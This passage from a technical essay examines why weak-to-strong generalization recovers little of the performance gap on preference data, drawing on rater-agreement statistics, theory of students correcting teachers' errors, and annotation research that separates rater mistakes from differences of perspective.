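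Sampling error still probably does not explain the low PGR in OpenAI's data. It should scatter results in both directions, but Burns and colleagues found values near 10% for students and teachers of many sizes.

### From agreement rates to accuracy limits

Nobody observes the flip rate directly, but it can be estimated from how often raters agree. Two raters agree if both record the true label or both flip it. The probability of agreement, A, is therefore

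A = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e), which gives e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2.

If raters flip labels at rate e, a model's accuracy against one rater's choices can be at most 1 − e. This calculation assumes that raters have only two options, that they flip labels independently, and that the flip rate is the same for every rater and pair.

The last assumption matters most. At the opposite extreme, raters might agree completely on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. An agreement rate of 72% would then mean that 44% of pairs are unanimous and 56% are toss-ups. The best possible accuracy would be 44% plus half of 56%, or 72%. The true limit must lie between these extremes, from A to 1 − e, so the agreement rate is the lowest value the limit can take, although people often read it as the highest. Inoshita cites simulations in which agreement between raters was likewise not an upper bound on a model's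 performance.

Published agreement rates vary a good deal. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), contractors comparing summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Agreement was nearly 80% in *TaP* (2025), which used 300 prompts and allowed ties. The following table converts these rates into limits.

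| Source | Raters compared | Agreement | Flip rate if even | Accuracy limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Contractors who labeled training data | 72.6% | 16% | 73–84% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Contractors who did not | 77.3% | 13% | 77–87% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Contractors | 72% | 17% | 72–83% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* | Researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 25% | 63–75% |
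| *TaP* | Annotators, ties allowed | about 80% | 11% | 80–89% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Judges of persuasiveness | 56% | 33% | 56–67% |

In the summary study, replacing one contractor's label with the most common label among three raised agreement with the researchers' own choices from 72% to 77%. If every label were equally likely to be flipped, agreement would have risen to 78%. If the pairs were a mixture of unanimous ones and toss-ups, agreement would not have risen, because the majority label on a toss-up is as random as a single label. The result is much closer to the first prediction, which suggests that most of the disputed pairs had a majority side and that the accuracy limit was closer to 83% than to 72%. It does not show whether the minority had made mistakes or had different tastes.

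Flip rates do vary somewhat, though. In the same study, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient contractors on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. By the flip formula, gaps would shrink to 0.55 of their true size in the first group and to 0.84 in the second. In the earlier example of close calls and clear pairs, these factors would lower PGR only from 73% to 68%. *HREF* (2024) also found that agreement varied by task, from 59.5% to 74.3%, when it compared each of four raters with the others.

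Counting a tie against a definite choice as a full disagreement would overstate the flip rate. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators judged 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were of this kind. When two annotators both picked a side, they agreed well.

If the raters behind OpenAI's preference data agreed about as often as the InstructGPT contractors, a uniform flip rate of 16% would have shrunk every accuracy gap by a third. Undoing the flips would raise the accuracies of the teacher, student and ceiling from 62%, 63% and 72% to about 68%, 69% and 83%. The gap between teacher and ceiling would widen from 10 points to 15, but PGR would remain 10%. Disagreement of this kind can explain part of the small gain in points, but none of the low PGR.

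Anthropic Helpful has low agreement and high recovery. The 63% agreement rate comes from the project that produced this dataset. The Llama student and its ceiling model both reached about 73% accuracy, which is close to the top of the estimated range. That range is uncertain because the researchers and crowdworkers may have applied different standards. The gap was also small.

### Estimates of irreducible error

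Repeated labels on the same item allow a more careful estimate of the error that no model can avoid. Inoshita made such estimates for GoEmotions, a collection of nearly 58,000 texts that people had labeled with emotions. A standard classifier misclassified 38.8% of the test items when sorting them into seven categories. Depending on the statistical method, the estimated unavoidable error was between 38% and 103% of the classifier's error. The highest estimates must be too high, because unavoidable error cannot exceed the error a classifier actually makes.

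The estimates vary so much because each text has only about three labels. If the population is evenly split on a two-option item, three random raters will be unanimous a quarter of the time and divided two to one otherwise, so the majority's share will average 75%. Simply counting votes would then put the unavoidable error at 25%, when it is really 50%. Methods that correct for this can overestimate it, in part because they count careless labels as real ambiguity.

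Inoshita therefore claimed only that at least about 33% of the classifier's errors on GoEmotions are irreducible, a result that held under every choice of method. For judgments of offensiveness and irony, which have two options like preference pairs, the cautious estimates were 41% and 36% of a classifier's errors. All these figures are specific to the population of raters and to the instructions, context and labels used, so they could differ for another pool.

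A similar calculation for preferences gives an equally wide range. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues were wrong on 27.6% of pairs from familiar raters. Agreement between raters of 72.6% puts the unavoidable error between 16% and 27%, or from about three-fifths to nearly all of the models' errors. Even at the top of that range, a student could have a high PGR, because the teacher and the ceiling model face the same unavoidable errors.

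## Which teacher errors a stronger student can correct

Random mistakes in the test labels leave the performance gap recovered (PGR) unchanged on average. Mistakes in the teacher's labels matter more, because the student trains on them. The student tends to correct these mistakes unless it can predict when the teacher will make them.

### Random and systematic errors

Imagine 100 questions that look alike to the student and all have the answer "yes". The teacher gets 30 of them wrong, and nothing the student can detect sets those 30 apart. The student must therefore give all 100 questions the same probability p of "yes". Its average loss is

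loss = −0.7 × log p − 0.3 × log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.7. Since 0.7 is above one half, the student answers "yes" every time. It gets all 100 questions right after learning from labels that were only 70% accurate. This takes enough data, because in a small group of similar questions the wrong labels can outnumber the right ones by chance.

Now suppose the 30 questions are the longest ones, and the teacher gets them wrong because they are long. A student that can detect length will lower its loss from 0.61 to nearly zero by answering "yes" to short questions and "no" to long ones. Training therefore pushes the student toward the teacher's mistake, and more data only makes the pattern clearer. The student ends up 70% accurate, like its teacher.

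*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) points out that a weak model gets particular inputs wrong rather than mislabeling at random. Its mistakes are random only to a student that cannot predict them, so the same labels can act as noise for one student and as a learnable rule for another.

### Experiments with artificial errors

Burns and colleagues tested both kinds of error on SciQ, a set of simple science questions. They ran the questions through a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activity as a list of numbers, called features. Each teacher was a linear classifier that could use only the first part of the list, between 10 and 1,000 features. The student could use the whole list, so it could reproduce any teacher exactly by ignoring the features that teacher couldn't use.

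The teachers learned from gold labels on 10,000 questions and then labeled another 13,000 for the student. The student barely outperformed them. It agreed with its teacher much more often than the teacher was right, so it had copied many of the teacher's mistakes.

Next, the researchers randomly flipped enough gold labels to match the accuracy of the earlier teachers, which ranged from 57.6% to 84.5%. This time, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

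Another experiment mixed random errors with the teacher's own mistakes by flipping up to 10% of the labels from the teacher with 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as the teacher had been before the flips. It had filtered out the random errors but kept the teacher's mistakes. Labels from an ordinary weak model probably resemble this mixture, since a student can predict some of the model's mistakes but not others.

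On ordinary language tests, Burns and colleagues compared several sets of labels with the same error rate. One set came from a real weak teacher, and the others were gold labels that they had flipped on random examples, the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the examples where the ceiling model was least confident, or the examples it got right with the most confidence. PGR varied widely between the sets. Students copied errors on the longest prompts much sooner than they copied a real teacher's errors, while with random flips they often kept improving throughout training.

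In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every prompt stating whether the teacher thought the answer was correct, so the student could copy the teacher just by repeating it. The average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks.

Preference data contains many patterns that are easy to copy. If a teacher overrates long answers, for example, a student can learn the same bias because it can detect length at least as well as the teacher can. However, in experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did.

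### When disagreement with the teacher is a gain

A theorem makes the link between copying and improvement exact. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

The teacher's error and the student's error are each measured as the average squared distance from the truth. The misfit is the average squared distance between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels, and it measures how much of those labels the student failed to learn. The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit.

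For example, suppose that the true score of an answer is 2a, where a measures its accuracy. The teacher's score is 3a + 2q, where q is a quirk of the teacher's that the student cannot represent. Let a and q be independent, each with mean 0 and mean square 1. The teacher's mean squared error is then (3 − 2)² + 2² = 5. The student's best imitation is 3a, which leaves a misfit of 2² = 4 to the teacher's scores and an error of (3 − 2)² = 1 against the true score. The student drops the quirk but copies the teacher's exaggerated weight on accuracy.

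The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The task is to predict a number, and squared distance measures the error.
- The functions available to the student form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also available. All linear functions of a fixed list of features form such a set.
- The true function belongs to that set.
- The student has enough data to find the function in the set that lies closest to the teacher.

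The proof is geometric. The student is the point in the set nearest to the teacher, and the truth is also in the set. Because the set is convex, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which rearranges to the inequality.

A second theorem relaxes the last two assumptions but adds error terms, which shrink as the student's representation improves and the amount of data grows. In experiments on synthetic data and on properties of molecules, such as solubility, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit.

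Charikar and colleagues also swapped the roles, making the model with the better representation the teacher. The student was then less accurate than the teacher by about the size of the misfit, the amount by which the two disagreed. Disagreement with the teacher is therefore a gain only if the student is closer to the truth, and the size of the disagreement does not show which model is closer.

### Wrong labels with correctly labeled neighbors

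Lang and colleagues explain how a student can correct its teacher's errors in classification tasks, and how it can learn about cases the teacher left unlabeled. In their example, the teacher is a crude rule for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label.

Suppose a teacher labels reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible". A student that only counts words can fit this rule perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words, but it then has no basis for labeling reviews that contain neither. The teacher mislabels a negative review that contains "incredible", but correctly labels paraphrases of it that contain "horrible" instead. A student that represents reviews by their meaning and gives paraphrases the same label therefore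 cannot copy the mistake without contradicting those correct labels.

This argument needs two conditions. The student must be robust, which here means that it usually gives an example and its neighbors the same label. The data must also have a property called expansion, which means that correctly labeled examples have enough mislabeled neighbors. The constant c measures it. If c is 0.8, for instance, any relevant group that contains 10% of the correctly labeled reviews must have neighbors among at least 8% of the mislabeled ones. For a fully robust student that fits the teacher's labels reasonably well, the result is

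student's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α × (1 − 1.5c),

where α is the teacher's error rate. The last term is negative when c is above two-thirds, and a strong enough expansion guarantees that the student beats its teacher.

Lang and colleagues measured these quantities for a linear classifier built on SentenceBERT, a model that represents text by meaning. On negative reviews that the rule had labeled, the rule was wrong 11% of the time, the student disagreed with it 12% of the time, and c was 0.85. The formula limits the student's error to about 9%, and a tighter version limits it to 5%. The actual error was 4% in the worst of five training runs.

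On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time, c was only 0.50, and the student was wrong 35% of the time, so the student did not correct the rule. On reviews the rule left unlabeled, the student was wrong on 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, which is much better than guessing.

The argument works poorly for preferences. A paraphrase of a positive review is still positive, but making a chatbot's answer shorter or warmer may change which answer a rater prefers. Neighboring examples can therefore have different labels, and a student that treats them alike may erase a difference the rater cared about.

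### Later theory and the assumption of one target

Several later theories remove other restrictions but still assume a single truth. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the misfit result to classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does not require the student's functions to form a convex set or include the truth. Its inequality has the same form as the original, plus an extra term.

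The leftover term vanishes when the student matches the average prediction of all the teachers that could have trained it. Teachers trained on different samples make some different mistakes (the variance in a bias-variance analysis) and some shared ones (the bias). Averaging cancels the variance and leaves the bias. Xu and colleagues still measure every error against one ground-truth function.

For linear regression, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. The student inherits the teacher's errors on the concepts it learns and filters out the teacher's noise elsewhere, but the teacher's blind spots limit how well the student can perform. Most such theories give the student an advantage, such as greater capacity, stronger regularization or early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a student with none of these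 advantages and finds that a limited number of labeled examples still prevents it from copying the teacher exactly.

Awano and Suzuki's setting is closer to preferences because the true reward is a sum of several components, each with its own feature. The student starts with partial knowledge of all of them, and a teacher specialized in one component brings out the matching feature without destroying the others. However, the components still add up to a single reward.

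The most useful result for this question comes from *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026), which constructs two situations where the student sees the same inputs and teacher labels but the truth differs. Let u, z and v be independent features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can represent u and z but not v. The teacher's score is 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z.

| True score | Teacher's squared error | Student's squared error | Change in error |
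|---|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | 1 higher |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 lower |

The student drops v in both cases. If the true score is ½u + v, the teacher was right about v and the student loses correct information. If the true score is the opposite, the teacher was wrong about v and dropping it helps. No amount of unlabeled data can show the student which case it is in, because everything it can observe is the same in both.

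Li and Cai show that the number of gold labels needed to choose between teachers depends on how many directions of the problem remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. A fairly small set of human labels might therefore be enough to choose between a few candidate students.

These theories of learning from a weak teacher all assume a single true score. They don't cover the case where the two scores belong to two groups of raters. Both scores would then be valid, and the same student would be better by one group's score and worse by the other's.

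### Trusting the student's own judgment

The confidence term that Burns and colleagues used on language tests reduces copying by training the student partly on its own answers. The full confidence loss is

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, teacher) + α × CE(student, student's hard answer).

CE is the cross-entropy, the same loss as in the example with 100 questions. The hard answer is 1 if the student's probability exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the threshold so that half the probabilities in each batch exceed it, which suits tests with equal numbers of both answers.

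The weight α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. So the student first learns from the teacher what the task is, then relies more and more on its own predictions.

The two terms are equivalent to training on a single mixed target,

target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's hard answer.

Suppose the right answer is "yes" but the teacher gives it a probability of 0.3. Plain training pulls the student toward 0.3. If the student already leans toward "yes" and α is 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and the student keeps its correct answer. The same formula also preserves the student's mistakes. If the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and the student leans toward the wrong answer, the target falls to 0.175.

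The method should therefore help when the student is right in most of its disagreements with the teacher. Consistent with this, it produced large gains on language tests when the student was far bigger than its teacher. It helped little or did harm on tasks where larger models eventually do worse even with gold labels. The method reduced agreement with the teacher mainly on the teacher's mistakes, and in a few of the most successful cases the student agreed with the gold labels more than with the teacher's labels it had trained on.

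The confidence loss cannot help much if the student can copy the teacher too easily. When the prompt contained the teacher's opinion, the average performance gap recovered (PGR) with this loss was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks, although the loss still helped on several tasks.

In Xu and colleagues' theoretical analysis, a student is more likely to surpass its teacher when its predictions are more confident, meaning closer to 0 or 1. They also recommend a loss that reverses the roles of teacher and student, because it is less sensitive to the teacher's uncertainty. In their experiments, combining this loss with the usual one consistently improved the students.

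Confidence is riskier on preference data. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then looked for cases where the strong model was confidently wrong while the weak model was nearly undecided. The share of the strong model's errors that fit this pattern was most closely associated with how widely the strong model's predictions varied.

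Calling these cases "blind-spot deception" assumes that the human label is correct and that the weak model's uncertainty is a weakness. When people disagree about a pair, a probability near 0.5 may accurately estimate how they divide, and many raters may agree with the strong model's choice.

### Preferences may offer no single concept

In the successful cases, the teacher's labels imperfectly match one concept that the student already has. A model that understands whether a film review is positive can recognize that concept in labels produced by a crude rule, and when it then disagrees with the rule, it is usually right. Preference labels may not match a single concept in this way, because the student may have several coherent concepts of a good answer.

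Suppose someone asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. One answer gives the method in a sentence, and another compares vinegar with citric acid and explains how to rinse afterwards. Both are correct, and which one a reader prefers depends on whether they value brevity or thoroughness. A language model has probably read enough text by both kinds of people to predict either choice.

If 60% of raters prefer the thorough answer, a teacher that has learned this exactly gives that answer a probability of 0.6. Under the confidence loss with α at 0.75, a student that leans toward thorough answers gets a target of 0.9, while one that leans toward brief answers gets 0.15. The first target represents a divided opinion as nearly unanimous, and the second favors the minority's choice. The teacher's estimate was already right, so neither student has corrected an error.

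A student that departs from a teacher's 0.6 on a science question could be correcting an error. The loss does not distinguish this from the same departure on a preference judgment, so a confident student may replace the raters' values with its own in the same way that it corrects a factual mistake.

The problem can arise even with a single rater. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) models one person as holding several priorities, each of which ranks the options consistently. Its examples concern rules for difficult decisions, where someone may want both to save as many people as possible and to protect family members. If people judge chatbot answers in a similar way, even a careful rater's choices may not follow a single concept.

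How often a student's departures match the gold labels gives a rough test of the argument. On a preference pair, exactly one of two models that disagree matches the gold label. If the student disagrees with the teacher on a share D of the test pairs and matches the gold label on a share r of those, then

gain in accuracy = D × (2r − 1).

Suppose a student disagrees with its teacher on 15 of 100 pairs and gains one point, about the gain on OpenAI's preference data. It must have matched the gold label on 8 of those pairs and missed it on 7. Where it disagreed with the teacher, then, it predicted the raters' choices barely better than chance. Random mistakes by the raters would not explain so small a gain. If all 15 disagreements were real improvements and the raters had randomly flipped 16% of the labels, the student would still match about 13 and gain about 10 points.

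The figure of 15 is invented, but Burns and colleagues did find that larger students agreed less with their teachers on preferences as well as on language tests. On preferences, this lower agreement did not bring a higher PGR. We would expect that result if many of the disagreements were changes of taste, but also if the base models had a poor representation of which reply is better. In the second case, the disagreements would be poor guesses and have little to do with values.

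### Learning the majority's concept instead

A strong objection to this argument is that a student does not need all raters to agree, because it only has to learn which answer most of them prefer. The minority's choices then act like random flips and cancel out with enough data. In the kettle example, plain training with a target of 0.6 already leads the student to the majority's answer. A stable majority does not lower PGR either, so differences in raters' values are not enough to explain the small gain.

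Two results give the reply some support. Awano and Suzuki prove that a teacher's labels can bring out one of several features the student partly knows. The chat-trained Llama students also recovered most of the gap on several human preference datasets, and their earlier training as assistants may have given them a concept of a good answer close to a typical rater's.

However, the reply depends on two conditions. First, the teacher's labels must point to the majority's concept more clearly than to its rivals. If thoroughness and accuracy favored different answers on 30% of pairs, and the teacher sided with thoroughness on 53% of those, about 1,100 such pairs, or 3,700 pairs overall, would distinguish this from an even split at two standard errors. A large preference dataset contains far more pairs than that.

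The number of labels is therefore not the main difficulty, because a student can learn from more labels which concept the teacher follows, but not whether the raters follow it too. If most raters cared about accuracy, but a small teacher had learned to favor length because accurate answers were often longer, more labels would train the student more firmly to favor length. This is the copyable error from the SciQ experiment, and it can occur even when raters agree about values. It is more likely when several concepts are plausible, though, because the student has no single obvious alternative to return to.

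The other condition is that the majority's choices must form a concept the student can recognize. Most raters might want thorough answers about medicine, brief ones about kettles and something in between about travel. A student could represent each of these preferences without representing the boundaries between them. If those boundaries depend on the rater pool or its instructions, PGR falls, as it does for other preferences that depend on the pool.

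Even a student that learns the majority's choice perfectly loses some information. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) considers prompts with more than one acceptable answer and shows that a target with a single winner cannot preserve the whole set. Such a target treats a valid answer that fewer people chose the same as an invalid one. The gold labels usually have the same limitation, so this loss doesn't lower the measured PGR, which can be high even when a reasonable minority view has disappeared.

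The reply refutes the strongest version of the argument, that a student has nothing to learn from people who disagree with each other. It does not refute a narrower version, in which a student does badly because its concept of a good answer differs from the majority's, or because the teacher's labels don't show which concept the majority holds. If the narrower version is right, a student that disagrees with its teacher will usually match the raters' choices on pairs where careful raters agree, but only about half the time on pairs where raters are divided by taste. If the main problem were a poor representation of chatbot replies, the student's disagreements with its teacher should be unreliable on both kinds of pair.

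Testing this requires several labels per pair and a way to tell whether raters disagree because their tastes differ or because the two answers are nearly equal in quality. When the answers are nearly equal, the winner would be hard for a student to predict even if all the raters had the same values.

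## How annotation research tells mistakes from differences of perspective

When raters label the same text differently, dataset builders have to decide whether one of the raters made a mistake. Traditionally, they assume so and take a majority vote or write stricter instructions. A movement called perspectivism instead treats much of the disagreement as information.

Perspectivists make three claims: some questions have no single right answer, majority votes erase minority views, and developers should train and test models on individual labels. The claims don't depend on one another, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Only the first bears directly on whether a stronger student has any mistakes to correct.

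### The case for keeping disagreement

Aroyo and Welty (2015) gave an early statement of the view in *Truth Is a Lie*. They asked crowdworkers and medical experts which relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted medical terms. One sentence reported that gadolinium agents, used for patients with severe kidney failure, show signs of the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some raters chose "cause" and others "side effect". The task defined the two relations differently, but the sentence doesn't contain enough information to choose between them.

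Disagreement also distinguished clear sentences from vague ones. Every worker agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expresses treatment. They disagreed about a sentence that only implies antibiotics treat typhus, by describing how DDT was sprayed on the insects that carry the disease while antibiotics were in short supply. Adding workers beyond about 15 to 20 per sentence, up to 50, did not change the spread of answers.

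These examples concern vague language, and the raters need not have held different values. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for every plausible difference between labels, whether it comes from an ambiguous text, an uncertain rater, a real disagreement or several correct options. Slips of attention count as errors, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) also counts misunderstood instructions and faults in the labeling interface as errors. Plank's term is broader than perspective variation because it includes a rater's own uncertainty about a vague sentence.

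The claim that majority votes erase minority views follows partly from arithmetic. Suppose 20% of raters hold a different view of an item, nobody makes a mistake, and five randomly chosen raters label it. The minority view wins the vote about 6% of the time.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated this situation with 150 raters, split 80 to 20 into two groups, and 500 items with five labels each. As the groups disagreed on more items, standard methods of combining labels stayed accurate for the larger group but became less accurate for the smaller one. The simulation shows what voting does to stable groups if they exist, but not how often they exist in real data.

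Real examples are harder to interpret. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) describes a project in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images. No radiologist agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them, and Cabitza and colleagues conclude that the majority represented everyone poorly. But ordinary mistakes could produce the same figure. If 13 people each have an independent 85% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, each will match the majority about 85% of the time, and the majority will almost always be right.

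Cabitza and colleagues distinguish weak perspectivists, who collect many labels for each item but may still reduce them to one, from strong perspectivists, who keep all the labels through training or testing. In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) argue for keeping them in testing too, for example by comparing a model's predicted probabilities with the share of raters who chose each label. They cite a 2021 competition on five datasets in which models that took account of disagreement nearly always matched those shares better.

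That is good evidence that such models predict raters' behavior, but that behavior includes carelessness. Ivey and colleagues warn that a model trained on every individual label will probably give too much weight to mistakes.

By 2026 the perspectivist view had become common in research. In their survey *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) describe a shift from seeking consensus to modeling disagreement explicitly. For a review of work from 2020 to 2025, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) narrowed 30,897 records to 3,042. In their account, treating disagreement as technical noise is part of a "consensus trap".

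Even when a dataset keeps every rater's label, researchers still have to work out which differences are mistakes, a problem that Plank lists among the field's open challenges. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what each rater believes the right label to be from how reliably the rater expresses that belief. This separation is useful but doesn't identify every mistake, because a rater who has misread the instructions can express a mistaken belief very reliably. Researchers have tried several tests, and each detects some kinds of mistake and misses others.

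### Asking the same rater again

A rater with a settled view should give the same answer when asked the same question again, while one who is guessing will often change it. If raters agree with their own earlier answers much more than with each other's, they probably hold different settled views.

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) chose 50 items from each of four language tasks, all items on which earlier raters had disagreed, and had 16 crowdworkers label every item twice, two weeks apart. In an experiment on hate speech, *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) analyzed the labels that 22 bilingual raters gave 96 texts in two rounds, at least two weeks apart.

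| Task | Agreement between raters (%) | Agreement with own earlier label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a text is offensive | 68.3 | 74.4 |
| Whether a text is positive, negative or objective | 63.6 | 69.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6 | 72.6 |
| Whether a word such as "it" refers to something | 76.2 | 80.5 |
| Whether a text is hateful (separate experiment) | 64.2 | 74.5 |

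Raters contradicted themselves on about a quarter of the items. On tasks with two options, a little algebra shows how much of the disagreement between people this inconsistency could produce. Let S be the rate at which raters agree with themselves and B the rate at which they agree with each other. Let d be the share of items on which two raters' settled views differ. If all raters are equally consistent, then

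B = (1 − d)S + d(1 − S), which gives d = (S − B) / (2S − 1).

For offensive language, two raters disagreed on 31.7% of the items, but inconsistency alone would have made them disagree on 25.6%. This makes d 0.061/0.488, or about 12%. About four-fifths of the disagreement could therefore have arisen even if everyone had held the same settled views. That share is surprisingly high for a judgment that people often treat as a matter of values, although the sample was small and the items were unusually contentious.

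The same formula gives 21% for hate speech, but that estimate is much less reliable because the formula assumes that raters are equally consistent, and those raters' agreement with themselves ranged from 20% to 92%. If half the raters always gave the right answer and the other half always guessed, they would on average agree with themselves 75% of the time and with each other 62.5% of the time. This is close to the measured figures, yet it involves no difference in settled views. Unequal consistency is a less plausible explanation for the results of the four-task experiment, where every rater's self-agreement was between 67.5% and 81.5%.

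The gap was widest for inference between sentences, which researchers usually consider one of the more objective tasks. Some stable disagreement evidently comes from how people read a text rather than what they value.

Asking raters to judge the same item twice can mislead researchers in other ways. A rater who misunderstood the instructions may make the same mistake two weeks later, and this will look like a settled view. A rater who remembers the earlier answer will seem more consistent, and one who has reconsidered and changed their mind will seem careless.

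Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues also tried to classify individual items. They expected raters to often disagree with one another on subjective items but to each give the same answer when asked again. On ambiguous items, they expected raters to be inconsistent with themselves as well. Two researchers then labelled each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their labels had no significant relation to the agreement figures.

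This failure leaves open whether the classification works. The two researchers were a weak standard to test against because they agreed poorly with each other, with kappa scores from 0.02 to 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figures for single items were also imprecise. With only 16 raters, sampling error alone would move an item's self-agreement by about 11 points, and the actual spread was 16. Estimating how much noise a dataset contains therefore takes far fewer repeated labels than identifying which items it affects.

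Changes in disagreement over the course of a project can also help distinguish mistakes from differences of perspective. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* examines political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In every batch, raters confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels. The 2026 study attributes this to indirect criticism that lies between factual statement and opinion. Agreement fell sharply in later batches as confusion spread across all pairs of labels, which the study attributes to raters labeling without paying close attention and to their schedules drifting apart. Consistent confusion between two particular labels suggests a real feature of the texts. If the later texts were no harder, a general rise in confusion suggests fatigue.

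### Adding raters

As the number of raters grows, their ratings should form a single peak at the true answer if they are making random mistakes around it, but two peaks should persist if they hold two different views.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, looked for such peaks in judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. Raters moved a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing raters who correlated poorly with the others or had given too few usable ratings, the researchers had 496 sentence pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They rescaled each person's ratings because people use sliders differently.

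For each sentence pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, and the other could combine several if that fit the data better. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings set aside, so that a chance cluster in the training ratings would not count as a second view.

About 20% of the pairs had a second peak containing more than a fifth of the weight, and few had a third. In one case, raters disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. The experiment therefore supports the claim that some questions lack a single answer, although most of the questions it tested had one, since a single curve was enough for most pairs.

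Missing context did not seem to cause the disagreement. In a second experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave raters single words, full sentences or whole paragraphs. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 with words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with paragraphs. The evidence that ratings formed several peaks was also stronger with sentences or paragraphs than with words alone. Fatigue from reading longer texts could explain the extra variance, but it should scatter ratings widely rather than gather them into separate peaks.

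They also found that BERT, a language model, did not learn this spread when trained on ordinary single labels. Even where it predicted the majority's answer correctly, the mismatch between its probabilities and the human ratings was 0.37, whereas sampling error alone would give 0.03. A model's uncertainty about an item is therefore a poor guide to whether people disagree about it.

If a sentence misleads many raters in the same way, their shared mistake forms a peak in the ratings, so two peaks do not prove that both views are reasonable. Differences of taste can also produce a single broad peak when tastes vary smoothly from person to person.

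The method is even less informative for the usual preference pair, where each rater can only choose A or B. Fifty raters who split 30 to 20 might have firm but opposite preferences, or they might all be undecided and lean slightly toward A. Adding raters would give a more precise estimate of the split but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Researchers would need a finer scale, such as one for strength of preference, or repeated choices by the same people.

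### Asking for reasons

A direct way to find mistakes is to ask raters why they chose a label and let them reconsider. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) took 500 inference questions on which earlier raters had disagreed and had four raters label them, explaining each label in one sentence. Raters could give a question more than one label, and they produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs.

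At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who had written it. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the raters who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

In one example, a text says that a newspaper's price for certain inserts might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the question is whether they can cost as much as $5. One rater answered no because the text says "5 or 6 cents, not $5". The same rater rejected this explanation on a second reading, presumably because a statement about the lowest price doesn't rule out a price of $5.

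Raters stood by 89% of their explanations, but they identified errors of their own on 188 of the 500 questions. Removing the explanations that their writers rejected raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The average number of different labels per question fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so careful rereading removed about a third of the variation beyond one label per question and left the rest.

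When other raters decided which explanations made sense, agreement rose further, to 0.69. This increase is weaker evidence of error, because an explanation was kept only if at least two of the other three raters accepted it. That amounts to another majority vote, which could remove a reasonable minority reading. Self-checking avoids that problem, but a rater who sees three colleagues' explanations may still defer to them. It is also slow, with each person spending about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second.

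Researchers cannot easily save this time by guessing raters' reasons themselves. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) compared raters' own explanations with a classification linguists made afterwards, and the two matched poorly, with an alpha of 0.30. In about 13% of cases, raters gave the same label for different reasons, so agreement can also hide different readings.

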